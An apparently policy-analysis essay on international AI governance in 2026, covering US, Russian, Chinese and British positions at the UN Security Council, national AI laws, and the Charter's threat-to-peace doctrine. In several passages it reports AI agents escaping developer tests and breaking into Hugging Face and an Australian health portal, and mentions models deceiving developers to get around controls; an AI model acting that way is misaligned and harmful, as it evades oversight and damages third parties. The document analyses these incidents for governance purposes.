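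In 2025, Kratsios said that he expected AI to bring higher productivity and scientific breakthroughs, and that broad over-regulation would stifle them, according to the United Nations transcript. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, made a similar argument in June 2026. He said that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity and that each should aim for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

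Another argument for national rules is that they make mistakes easier to notice and correct. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If one country's rule delays a useful medical system, or fails to stop a dangerous one, other countries can see the result and choose differently. A single worldwide rule would remove that comparison, and the governments that wrote it would have to agree again before anyone could change it. That is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

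Kratsios also said that over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that people will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". The Biden administration's representative had already warned the Council in July 2023 against using AI to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). An international body that could shut down any laboratory would have enormous power over the technology, and governments would compete to control it. Bengio also fears concentrated power, but he would use licences to restrain companies, while Kratsios is more worried about the licensing authority.

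Another argument for national control is accountability. Kratsios put his trust in citizens, statesmen and sovereign nations rather than in "bureaucratic management". American voters can remove a president or a Congress that handles AI badly, but not the officials of a UN agency or the Chinese and Russian governments that sit on the Council.

Accountability to voters has a drawback for other countries, because an election can change policy. Nine months after the Biden administration convened the Council's second AI meeting, Kratsios told the Council that "so-called existential risk" was an ideological fixation. A foreign government that relies on American self-restraint has to accept that American voters can end that restraint in elections where its own citizens have no vote.

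Distrust of rivals may be the hardest of the American reasons to answer. A country that keeps an agreement to slow down loses ground to one that cheats, and cheating is easier where the press and the courts are weak. Some American analysts also doubt that China wants rules for the sake of safety. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese diplomatic campaign on AI governance, including at a UN meeting in May 2026, as a threat to the American lead. Chinese commentators, for their part, said before the two presidents met in September that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Such distrust is a good reason to refuse promises that nobody can check and to develop the means of checking them, which Bengio and Amodei both asked the Council to support.

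All these reasons count much more against a world regulator than against modest cooperation. A shared definition of an AI incident would not put anyone in charge of American laboratories. Small commitments can grow, though, which is the risk Kratsios's word "drift" describes. The ozone treaties grew from shared research to binding cuts in two years, so a government that wanted only the research would have had reason to object at the start. But the United States can veto any binding Council decision, so its voluntary commitments there cannot become legal duties without its consent.

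The administration's view of the UN makes its position more awkward. Esther Brimmer, a former assistant secretary of state, writes in *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that the administration sees peace and security as the UN's main, and preferably only, focus. In his September 2026 speech to the General Assembly, Donald Trump thanked the Security Council for condemning Iran's attacks on shipping. If losing control of AI is a security problem, Washington should object less to the Council's involvement than to that of any other part of the UN.

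Trump said that week that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. The White House does look isolated in playing down the danger so much, but it is less isolated in opposing a global regulator, since India and Argentina also used speeches that week to defend national choice or resist early regulation.

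### Russia's objection to the Council

Russia has questioned the Council's role since the first AI meeting. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and said the subject needed expert discussion in specialised forums, which might take several years. Russia's 2025 statement took a view of the danger close to Bengio's. According to the United Nations transcript, the Russian representative warned that a race to develop AI without enough attention to safety could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk. Kratsios had dismissed that idea earlier in the same meeting.

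Russia opposed giving the Security Council responsibility for AI. Its representative said that Western states had too many seats on the Council and might use them to impose rules that preserved their technological lead. He wanted the UN's cybersecurity mechanism to handle cyberattacks that use AI, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to handle military uses. He said Russia still wanted the UN as a whole to coordinate work on AI, and he asked members not to mistake its position for hostility to the organization.

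Alexander Repkin, another deputy ambassador, repeated much of this on 23 September 2026. He said that African, Asian and Latin American countries had too few seats for the Council to hear them properly, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He has a point, since Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28 per cent, but only a fifth of the Council's seats. But Western states cannot impose a rule on Russia through the Council, because Russia has a veto. Their main power is to decide what the Council discusses when they hold the presidency, as France did that month.

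Repkin also objected to France's concept note because it treated AI only as a source of risk. He agreed that people must keep control of AI systems, but said that in practice each state decides how to ensure this. His examples included making systems more reliable, restricting the types of target, limiting how long and over what area a system operates, and switching it off in time. Most of these measures suit an armed drone, but they offer little guidance on a software agent escaping from a company's test, which was the reason for the meeting.

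Russia has also cited first a lack of progress in the Geneva weapons talks, and then progress in them, as reasons to keep the subject away from the Council. In 2025 its representative said it was too early for the Council to take up the subject because the specialised bodies had not yet agreed even on basic terms. After the Geneva group adopted a consensus report with a working definition of autonomous weapons in early September 2026, Repkin argued that the Council should not undermine this progress.

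Russia is open to international talks on AI, including military AI, if they are inclusive, run between governments and based on consensus. Talks between governments would give companies and researchers a smaller role than they have in the Global Dialogue, even though companies run the AI systems. Under consensus, Russia could still block any text, so it would give up nothing by moving from the Council to such a forum. The result would probably be slower talks and rules no stricter than the most reluctant government would accept.

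### The US–China channel on AI incidents

At a three-day summit in Washington, in the same week as the Council's briefing, Trump and Xi agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the channel on Friday 25 September, according to AFP's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China's foreign ministry published its own account the next day. The two governments had announced other channels for consultation when Trump visited Beijing in May. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, called the promise of those channels "uncertain".

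Under the September agreement, the governments will set up a channel to contact each other about AI incidents and hold talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next round due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

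China's one-page statement was light on details, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, an Associated Press report. The reported terms do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or let either side check what the other reports. They cover only communication, so neither government promised to restrain its developers.

A channel of this kind could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might reasonably suspect the US military. A quick message explaining the accident, with technical details that China could check, might stop them from retaliating. China could send the same kind of message if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American one. Companies in these two countries build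 nearly all the leading models, so a channel between the two governments covers many of the most dangerous misunderstandings.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the agreement in June and had the line working by the end of August, so such arrangements need not take long. But a line is useful only if both governments are willing to use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

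The governments can also only report incidents they know about. US officials could not have warned anyone about the Hugging Face attack in the days before OpenAI traced it. A channel between governments therefore depends on national laws that require companies to monitor their systems and report what they find. The channel would also have done little for Australia, which is not a party to the arrangement.

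Two days before the White House announced the agreement, Altman told the Council that countries that compete and don't much like each other have sometimes still worked together when faced with a powerful new technology, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. The agreement is modest evidence for that. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity but still accepted the agreement, which suggests that two governments can agree on what to do in an emergency without agreeing on how likely it is.

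### Britain's G20 plan and the rival coalitions

The UK wants something broader than a deal between two states. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that the heads of the AI companies "are telling us in stark terms" that governments cannot leave it to them to prevent disaster. According to 尚 and 谭, he also said that countries would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. Borenstein and Peltz reported that he promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

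On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). It is still a proposal with no agreed text. Burnham demands that people always keep control of AI, and Xi and Repkin have made the same demand in general terms. Independent checks would be much harder to agree on, because inspectors would have to see inside companies and perhaps government programmes.

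The G20 is a sensible place to try. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and they include all five permanent members of the Security Council as well as India, Brazil, Japan and South Africa. In 2019 it endorsed principles on AI that the United States, China and Russia all accepted, but these were voluntary and general. The G20 has no court or inspectors. Its leaders normally issue statements by consensus, so Britain would have to persuade the two governments that have objected most to the Council's role. Without their support, it could get only a weaker text or an agreement among fewer members.

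Another weakness in the plan is that Britain would be asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet imposed on companies at home. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. Waiting avoids writing a law that Britain might soon have to change.

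The UK has tried a smaller group before. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union to sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Russia later told the Council that such summits left out most of the world and could not speak for it. Even the countries that attend don't always agree. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the UK refused to sign the final statement.

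Other coalitions were active around the General Assembly in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes groups of like-minded states, the US–China deal and the UN's universal bodies as three levels of AI governance that might eventually converge. The call by Finland and Norway for testing before release, which belongs to the first level, asked for more than the US–China deal does, but most of its supporters have no leading AI developer in their own country to restrain.

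Some coalitions have little to do with safety. In June the United States presented its Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, a group it leads that works on the supply of chips and other materials for AI. In July China brought 28 other countries into its new AI organisation. Leaving AI to small groups could make it harder to agree on common safety rules if each power gathers its customers and suppliers into a bloc with its own standards. France warned the Council in 2025 that divided rules would lead to competition between rival models and a wider digital divide, according to the United Nations transcript.

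### What national law can already reach

National governments have more power over AI than the UN debate might suggest. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. No international body could have done that. The episode supports the claim that a single government can act quickly and with worldwide effect. However, it also meant that a government that users in other countries did not elect cut off their access to the models. The paper's title also suggests that Washington lacks good options between inaction and a shutdown.

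The European Union has written more of its powers into law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). These powers apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, individual states have gone further than Congress. The table draws on The Next Web, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

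| Law | Applies from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Lets the Commission evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days; protects whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
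| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Imposes similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The penalties differ greatly. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for larger companies, while the EU's maximum rises with the company's size. A large developer could treat New York's fine as a minor expense, though it might care more about the publicity.

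The wording of the laws matters as much as the penalties. California's law was in force throughout the summer of 2026, but under the version enacted in 2025, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of the Australian health portal hurt nobody, so the law probably did not require a report on that ground. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met that test in July. The law also does not require a company to warn a foreign government whose systems its agent has entered.

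Older kinds of law may fill some of the gap. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If the state wins, developers in California will have a reason to test their agents more carefully, including those they never plan to sell. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and this one may take years.

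The EU's AI Act generally does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and the main model in the July attack never reached the market. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, while some lawyers argued that the Act's research exemption covered such tests (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). The Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Those investigations should help establish whether Europe can regulate a test in California that causes harm elsewhere.

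The AI Act also exempts military, defence and national security uses. Governments seldom let a civilian regulator inspect their weapons programmes, and one country's regulator has no authority over another country's army. States therefore have to rely on agreements with each other to govern military AI, regardless of their views on the Security Council.

Kratsios wants accountable national governments to deal with AI, but the US Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models, none of which had become law by 4 December. Preferring national rules to global ones is reasonable, but the argument is less persuasive to other countries when it comes from a government that has not written such rules and whose president wants to leave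 AI as it is.

### Countries without a say

Leaving AI to national laws and small groups of states gives the most influence to countries with AI companies or large markets, and most countries have neither. According to the United Nations transcript, Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that a few countries were both developing AI and writing its rules, and that the world needed a common framework to limit the consequences. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI governance needed the legitimacy of the UN system.

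Most of the EU's 27 members have no frontier developer, but together they have a say in how American firms behave because companies do not want to lose access to their market. This approach works less well for poorer regions. A small country that bans a model does little harm to the developer while denying its own hospitals and businesses access.

The United States offers such countries access to its AI. In 2025 Kratsios described a programme to export complete American AI systems, and in 2026 he said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. Many governments would welcome this, since they ask for capacity more than anything else. But a customer has little control over the supplier, as the 18 days in June showed, and buying a model gives a country no influence over how its developer tests the next one.

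Defenders of small groups reply that such groups are quicker and include the states that can do something about the problem. The UN's record supports their case. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* observes that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram and that AI develops faster than diplomats can reach consensus. In three years of meetings on AI, the Security Council had not adopted any text devoted to it, while Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel at one summit.

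However, announcing a channel is easier than running one, and large groups can sometimes act quickly. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, the Soviet Union took two days to admit the accident publicly, and by then radiation alarms had gone off in Sweden. Five months later, governments adopted a convention, open to every state, that requires countries to promptly report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It entered into force the following month. The Soviet Union supported the convention, which left each country free to run its own nuclear industry.

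Most of Kratsios's objections would not apply to a similar duty for AI. States would only have to tell one another when an AI system under their jurisdiction had entered another country's computers, and pass on what that country needed to repair the damage. This would not slow research, require anyone to get a license or put an international official in charge of a laboratory. The United States has already accepted the principle of such contact with China, its main rival, but it has made no comparable public commitment to Australia, an ally whose computers an American company's agent has already breached.

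## Whether AI risk counts as a threat to the peace under the UN Charter

Russia's claim that AI in general is outside the Council's mandate is partly legal, and the UN Charter leaves most of that question to the Council's members. The Charter does not list the subjects that belong to peace and security or define a threat to the peace. It sets out a series of steps, from taking up a subject to imposing sanctions or using force, and each step requires members to accept a stronger claim about the danger. France needed little legal justification to hold its meeting in September 2026, but it would need much more to get a binding rule for AI laboratories.

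### From a discussion to a finding

Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The General Assembly may discuss the same questions, since the Council's responsibility is not exclusive. The Council must act in line with the UN's purposes and principles, and later chapters of the Charter set out its specific powers. Member states agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

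Article 24 gives the Council enough authority to debate AI. A member that wants a debate only has to persuade its colleagues that AI has some bearing on peace, not that it threatens anyone, and nine votes can overcome any objection. Under Article 31, the Council can also invite a country whose interests are specially affected to take part without a vote. This rule would have fit Australia's situation in September.

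Article 34 is more demanding. The Council may investigate a dispute, or any situation that might lead to friction between countries, to decide whether it is "likely to endanger" peace and security if it continues. The Council therefore needs less evidence to open an investigation than to reach that conclusion. If members reach it, they can recommend ways to settle the matter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. Any UN member can bring such a case to the Council, even if it has no seat there.

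A permanent member can veto an investigation. The great powers insisted on this in 1945 because they thought an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. But Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully. Under this rule, if Australia brought a dispute with the United States over the breach of Australia's health portal, the United States could not veto an inquiry. Members have rarely followed the rule in recent decades, though, partly because they can call a quarrel a "situation" instead of a dispute. Australia would also have to treat the breach as a disagreement with the US government and not only with OpenAI.

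Under Article 39, the Council can adopt enforcement measures only after it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of it or aggression by a state, according to the United Nations' record of past practice, *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or resort to armed force under Article 42.

| Step | Charter basis | What members have to accept | Veto | What can follow |
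|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussing a subject | Article 24 | It bears on peace and security | No | Meetings, and statements if all fifteen agree |
| Finding a danger to peace | Article 34 | The situation is likely to endanger peace if it continues | Yes, except for a party to the dispute | Recommendations |
| Finding a threat to the peace | Article 39 | A threat already exists | Yes | Sanctions, other binding duties or force |

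Once the Council has found a threat to the peace and ordered enforcement measures under Chapter VII, a government also loses one of the main defences it might use, that the matter is domestic. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would normally include the supervision of a company's software tests. Russia relied on a similar idea when it argued for national controls. But Article 2(7) does not limit enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

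In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that Security Council decisions can bind states even outside Chapter VII, depending on their wording. A finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39 allows the Council to take coercive measures but does not require it to, and the Council sometimes makes such a finding without imposing any duties.

### How much discretion the Council has

The most quoted ruling on Article 39 comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia prosecuted for crimes against civilians. The Council had created the tribunal in 1993 under Chapter VII, and Tadić's lawyers argued that it had no power to do so. On 2 October 1995 the appeals judges rejected that argument. They held that the Council has very wide discretion under Article 39, and that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than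 aggression is. They also held that this discretion is limited because the Council was created by a treaty, the UN Charter, and its findings must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

The judges did not have to test those limits, because a war was already under way in the former Yugoslavia. Their reasoning about civil wars is more useful for AI. The Charter's drafters in 1945 were thinking mainly of one state attacking another, but the Council soon moved beyond that model, as a commentary in The National (2026) points out. The judges observed that the Council had regularly treated civil wars as threats to the peace and that UN members generally accepted this. On that reasoning, what counts as a threat depends partly on what the Council has called a threat before and on whether other states accepted it.

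By then, the Council's members had extended the idea of a threat to the peace well beyond war. On 31 January 1992, at the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government, they agreed on a statement that is still cited in arguments about its mandate. They described non-military sources of instability "in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" as threats to peace and security. Supporters of Council action on AI can cite this sentence, but opponents can point out that in the next one the leaders left these problems to the UN membership as a whole, working through the appropriate bodies. The statement was not a finding about any particular danger, and it created no duties. The leaders were more definite about weapons of mass destruction, calling their spread a threat to international peace and security, and twelve years later the Council based binding rules on the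 same claim.

No legal rule clearly prevents the Council from calling some AI risk a threat to the peace, and no court routinely reviews such findings. In practice, the limit is whether nine members will vote for the finding and none of the five permanent members will veto it. The National's commentary argues that the power to define a threat has become inseparable from the interests of the five states with a veto. That is largely right, though it doesn't explain why those five have agreed on some unusual threats and not on others.

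### What the Council has called a threat before

Governments usually cite the same few cases when they argue about new threats. The wording of these cases varies more than the speeches about them suggest.

| Subject and text | Vote | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, resolution 1308 (17 July 2000) | 15–0 | The pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security" | Encouraged testing, counselling and prevention training for peacekeepers |
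| Terrorism, resolution 1373 (28 September 2001) | 15–0 | Acts of international terrorism "constitute a threat to international peace and security" | Under Chapter VII, every state must criminalise terrorist financing, freeze assets and deny safe haven |
| Weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors, resolution 1540 (28 April 2004) | 15–0 | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Under Chapter VII, every state must have laws and controls to keep such weapons from non-state actors |
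| Ebola, resolution 2177 (18 September 2014) | 15–0 | The "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Called for medical help and an end to travel bans; no duties under Chapter VII |
| COVID-19, resolution 2532 (1 July 2020) | 15–0 | The extent of the pandemic is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Demanded ceasefires in conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |
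| Climate change, draft resolution (13 December 2021) | 12–2, with China abstaining; Russia's vote was a veto | Would have described the effects of climate change as a key risk to peace, security and stability | None |

In resolution 1308, the Council said that AIDS might pose a risk, but it did not declare the disease a threat to the peace, although people often cite the resolution as having done so. Most of the resolution concerned UN peacekeepers, whom the Council sends abroad and for whom it has some responsibility. The resolution is a precedent for taking up a health problem, but a weak precedent for stronger action.

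The Council's most forceful resolutions concerned terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution covered international terrorism in general, not only the group responsible, and imposed open-ended duties on every state. Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of a network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology abroad. No attack had prompted it; the members acted on the danger that a terrorist might acquire weapons of mass destruction. This is the most helpful precedent for AI because it shows that the Council will sometimes find a threat before the harm it fears has occurred.

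The Ebola resolution shows that the Security Council can find a threat to the peace even when no government or armed group has caused it. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both recently come through civil wars, Liberia still hosted a UN peacekeeping mission, and Council members feared that the disease would undo the progress there. More than 130 countries sponsored the resolution. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise includes natural disasters among the threats the Security Council assesses, alongside civil wars, terrorism and the spread of arms.

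Death tolls do not easily explain these findings. When the Council adopted its resolution on COVID-19, the disease had killed about half a million people, nearly 200 times as many as Ebola had when the Council called that outbreak a threat to the peace. Yet the Council used the weaker phrase for COVID-19, which matches Article 34. Its members also took more than three months to agree, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

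The Council adopted all five successful texts unanimously, and none of them restricted anything a permanent member wanted to keep. No Council member defends terrorists, weapons smugglers or viruses. Resolution 1540 was aimed at non-state actors and did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear arsenals. Most of the five texts were also closely tied to a specific crisis or to work the Council was already doing, such as peacekeeping.

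The climate draft had less of either advantage. Niger and Ireland proposed it, and 113 countries sponsored it. It would not have forced anyone to cut emissions, but it would have given the Council a continuing role in a subject that affects every large economy. Russia objected to treating climate change as a security matter in such general terms. India, the only other country to vote against it, argued that climate policy belonged in the UN negotiations where every country has a voice. China has made a similar argument about AI. Four years earlier, the Council had unanimously recognised, in a resolution on the Lake Chad region of Africa, that climate change was contributing to instability there. A finding about AI's part in one crisis would probably be easier to get than a finding about AI as a whole.

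Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and diplomats rarely give all their reasons for a vote. But AI compares badly with the successful cases on the factor that seems to have mattered most, because its leading developers are in the United States and China.

### France's argument about expertise

France's claim to the Council's attention rested on AI making cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Written out with the steps that France left implicit, the argument that the Center on International Cooperation summarises runs as follows:

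1. The Council already treats terrorism and the spread of chemical and biological weapons as threats to the peace.
2. A shortage of expertise is one of the things that keeps such weapons from people who want them.
3. AI reduces that shortage.
4. So AI makes a recognised threat worse.
5. So the Council may deal with AI.

The UK had made a looser version of the argument in 2024. Its representative told members that many scientific advances could have both civilian and military uses and concluded, "So there is a role for this Council", according to the UK government's *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves*. Fertiliser and passenger aircraft also have both uses. A year later the British speaker was closer to the French position, warning of new chemical and biological weapons that would be "ultra accessible to malign actors", as quoted in the UK government's *We must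 ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. Greater access is a better test than dual use because it depends on whether the technology has changed who can carry out an attack.

The test still needs to measure how much more a model helps an untrained person than other sources would, and whether that person could then overcome the remaining obstacles, such as buying the materials, growing a pathogen and spreading it. Universities and search engines also spread expertise, and they are not considered matters for Chapter VII. In September, Amodei treated biological weapons as the most urgent case, but a cautious government would not base a finding under Article 39 on a company executive's warning.

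Even if AI makes a recognised threat worse, it need not be a threat to the peace in its own right. Banks move money for terrorists, sometimes unknowingly, and in resolution 1373 the Council ordered states to stop that money without declaring banking a threat. It could treat AI the same way, relying on its existing findings about terrorism and weapons and considering what states should do about AI as a means to either. Members could then avoid arguing about whether AI itself is dangerous, a question they would be unlikely to settle.

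France's three fields also have different legal histories. Resolution 1540 covers biological and chemical weapons, but the Council has made no comparable finding about cyberattacks. In 2021, its members could not even agree on a presidential statement about them. France's argument is therefore weakest on cyberattacks, the only one of the three fields in which real incidents had occurred in the summer of 2026.

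### Misuse by an armed group

If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a pathogen and then released it, the Council would easily find a threat to the peace and would hardly need to mention AI, because international terrorism and the spread of biological weapons already count as such threats. Guterres warned in his November speech that military uses of AI could amplify risks in the life sciences, according to Xinhua.

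It is harder to say whether the Council could act before an attack, when all anybody knows is that a capable model is available. Resolution 1540 helps because its controls extend to "related materials", which the members defined to include technology that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, provided that a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on its own control list. A government that listed the weights of certain models would have a good argument that its existing duties applied to them. A model that no treaty, arrangement or national list covers would fall outside the definition, even if it could provide detailed information about viruses.

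The Council's counter-terrorism work has already begun to cover AI. On 11 September 2026, twelve days before the French meeting, members marked 25 years since the 2001 attacks. UN News expected speakers to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Members were also due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense negotiations over new language on technology, among other issues. If members find it this hard to agree on a text about terrorists' use of technology, they will find it harder to agree on one about the technology itself.

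### Attack by a state

If one state used AI to attack another, the attack would fall within the Charter's original purpose. The use of AI would make little legal difference, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply regardless of the weapons used. An AI-guided strike on a city could be a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, just as a strike by a human pilot could. The Council would have needed no doctrine on AI to deal with the autonomous munitions that Pakistan complained of in 2025.

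The legal status of most hostile computer operations is less clear. Governments generally tolerate spying because they all do it, and an AI agent that steals documents has not obviously used force, though one that shuts down a hospital's power supply might have. Operations that damage data or plant software for later use fall in between, and states disagree about how the law applies to them.

AI might also increase the risk of conflict between states before anyone attacks. Guterres called the possible use of AI in nuclear command and control "a recipe for catastrophe", and in 2025 Britain warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation. The Council could call such use a threat to the peace, since Article 39 does not require that force has already been used. But the five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each could veto a finding about how it controls them. The law is clearest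 on attacks by states, but that helps little when the attacker is a permanent member or an ally of one.

### Accidents at private companies

The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the Council as designed for identifiable actors, attributable conduct and threats that its members can recognise. The paper also calls the meaning of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". It focuses mainly on AI in conflict, where private companies and opaque systems make it hard to say who is responsible. An accident during a test at an AI company is even further from what the Council was designed for, because there may be no conflict and no attacker.

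Attribution, or working out who is responsible for an act, can fail in several ways. Investigators may not know which system was used, or they may know the system but not who was running it. They may also know both and still find that no government is legally responsible.

In an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the main obstacle is attributing the attack to a state. Once OpenAI had matched the attack to its own agents, nobody doubted whose they were. But under rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a government is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless, for example, it instructed or controlled that conduct. No evidence suggests that US officials did either, and the accident also lacked hostile intent.

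The Council must determine that a threat to the peace exists, but the Ebola resolution shows that it can do so without naming a culprit, so a lack of hostile intent does not rule out such a finding. It needs a culprit only if it wants to punish somebody. The Council does put companies on its sanctions lists, but usually for helping an armed group or a weapons programme, and it would be strange to treat a careless laboratory the same way. Guterres told members in November that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, and pointed to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as industries that earned trust this way. National regulators do most of the work of holding companies in those industries accountable.

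A government can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm. In a case that ran until 1941, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farmland across the border in the United States. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, although the government had not operated the smelter and the damage was unintended. The case is fairly similar to the Australian breach, because in both a private business accidentally caused damage in another country and its home government had the power to supervise it. But the two governments settled the Trail case by arbitration, one of the peaceful methods in Chapter VI, without needing to call the smelter a threat to the peace.

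An accident can still endanger peace if a government mistakes it for an attack. The Council has blamed the wrong group for an attack before. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, its members unanimously adopted resolution 1530, which blamed the Basque group ETA at the Spanish government's request. Islamist militants had carried out the bombings. An unexplained intrusion by AI agents would give the Council less evidence than the Madrid bombings, which left a physical crime scene.

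The Council could also make the opposite mistake and treat an attack as an accident. A state could order an attack with an AI agent and then call it a malfunction. Guterres warned that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability. If the Council treated every accident as harmless, governments would have a reason to pass off attacks as accidents. The only good protection against either mistake is evidence about what the agent did and who gave it instructions, and in July 2026 OpenAI held most of that evidence.

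### What the July 2026 break-in could support

The break-in at Hugging Face easily met the standard for a discussion. The victim had ties to two permanent members, and OpenAI expected other companies' models to have the same abilities soon. Barrot wrote that models acting outside the limits their designers set were a very real threat, and that France had judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. He also called the events accidents. Neither statement is a claim under Article 39, and France did not need to make one for the Council to discuss the break-in.

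An investigation under Article 34 would have been barely defensible. The members would have had to say that the situation might lead to friction between countries, but France and the United States were not in dispute over the attack, and both companies were cooperating. If the victim had been a government ministry in a country on bad terms with Washington, the four days between the announcement of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible could have been dangerous. The Australian breach was a better case for an inquiry because the agent had entered a government's system.

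It would have been harder to conclude that the situation was likely to endanger peace. Article 34 refers to the continuance of a situation, and the attack was over, so members would have had to focus on the continued testing of capable agents behind barriers that did not hold. By 23 September they had more evidence of this than in July, including the intrusions by Claude models. That evidence makes a reasonable case that further accidents will happen, but it does not show that they are likely to set states against each other, which is closer to what members would have had to find.

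The evidence would have supported wording like that of the HIV/AIDS resolution. Members could have written that the escape of AI agents from their developers' control, if unchecked, may pose a risk to international stability. They could have agreed to this without naming a culprit, predicting the next incident or creating any duties. It would also have been the Council's first agreed position on the subject. The United States probably would not have accepted it, given how firmly Kratsios opposed any move towards global governance.

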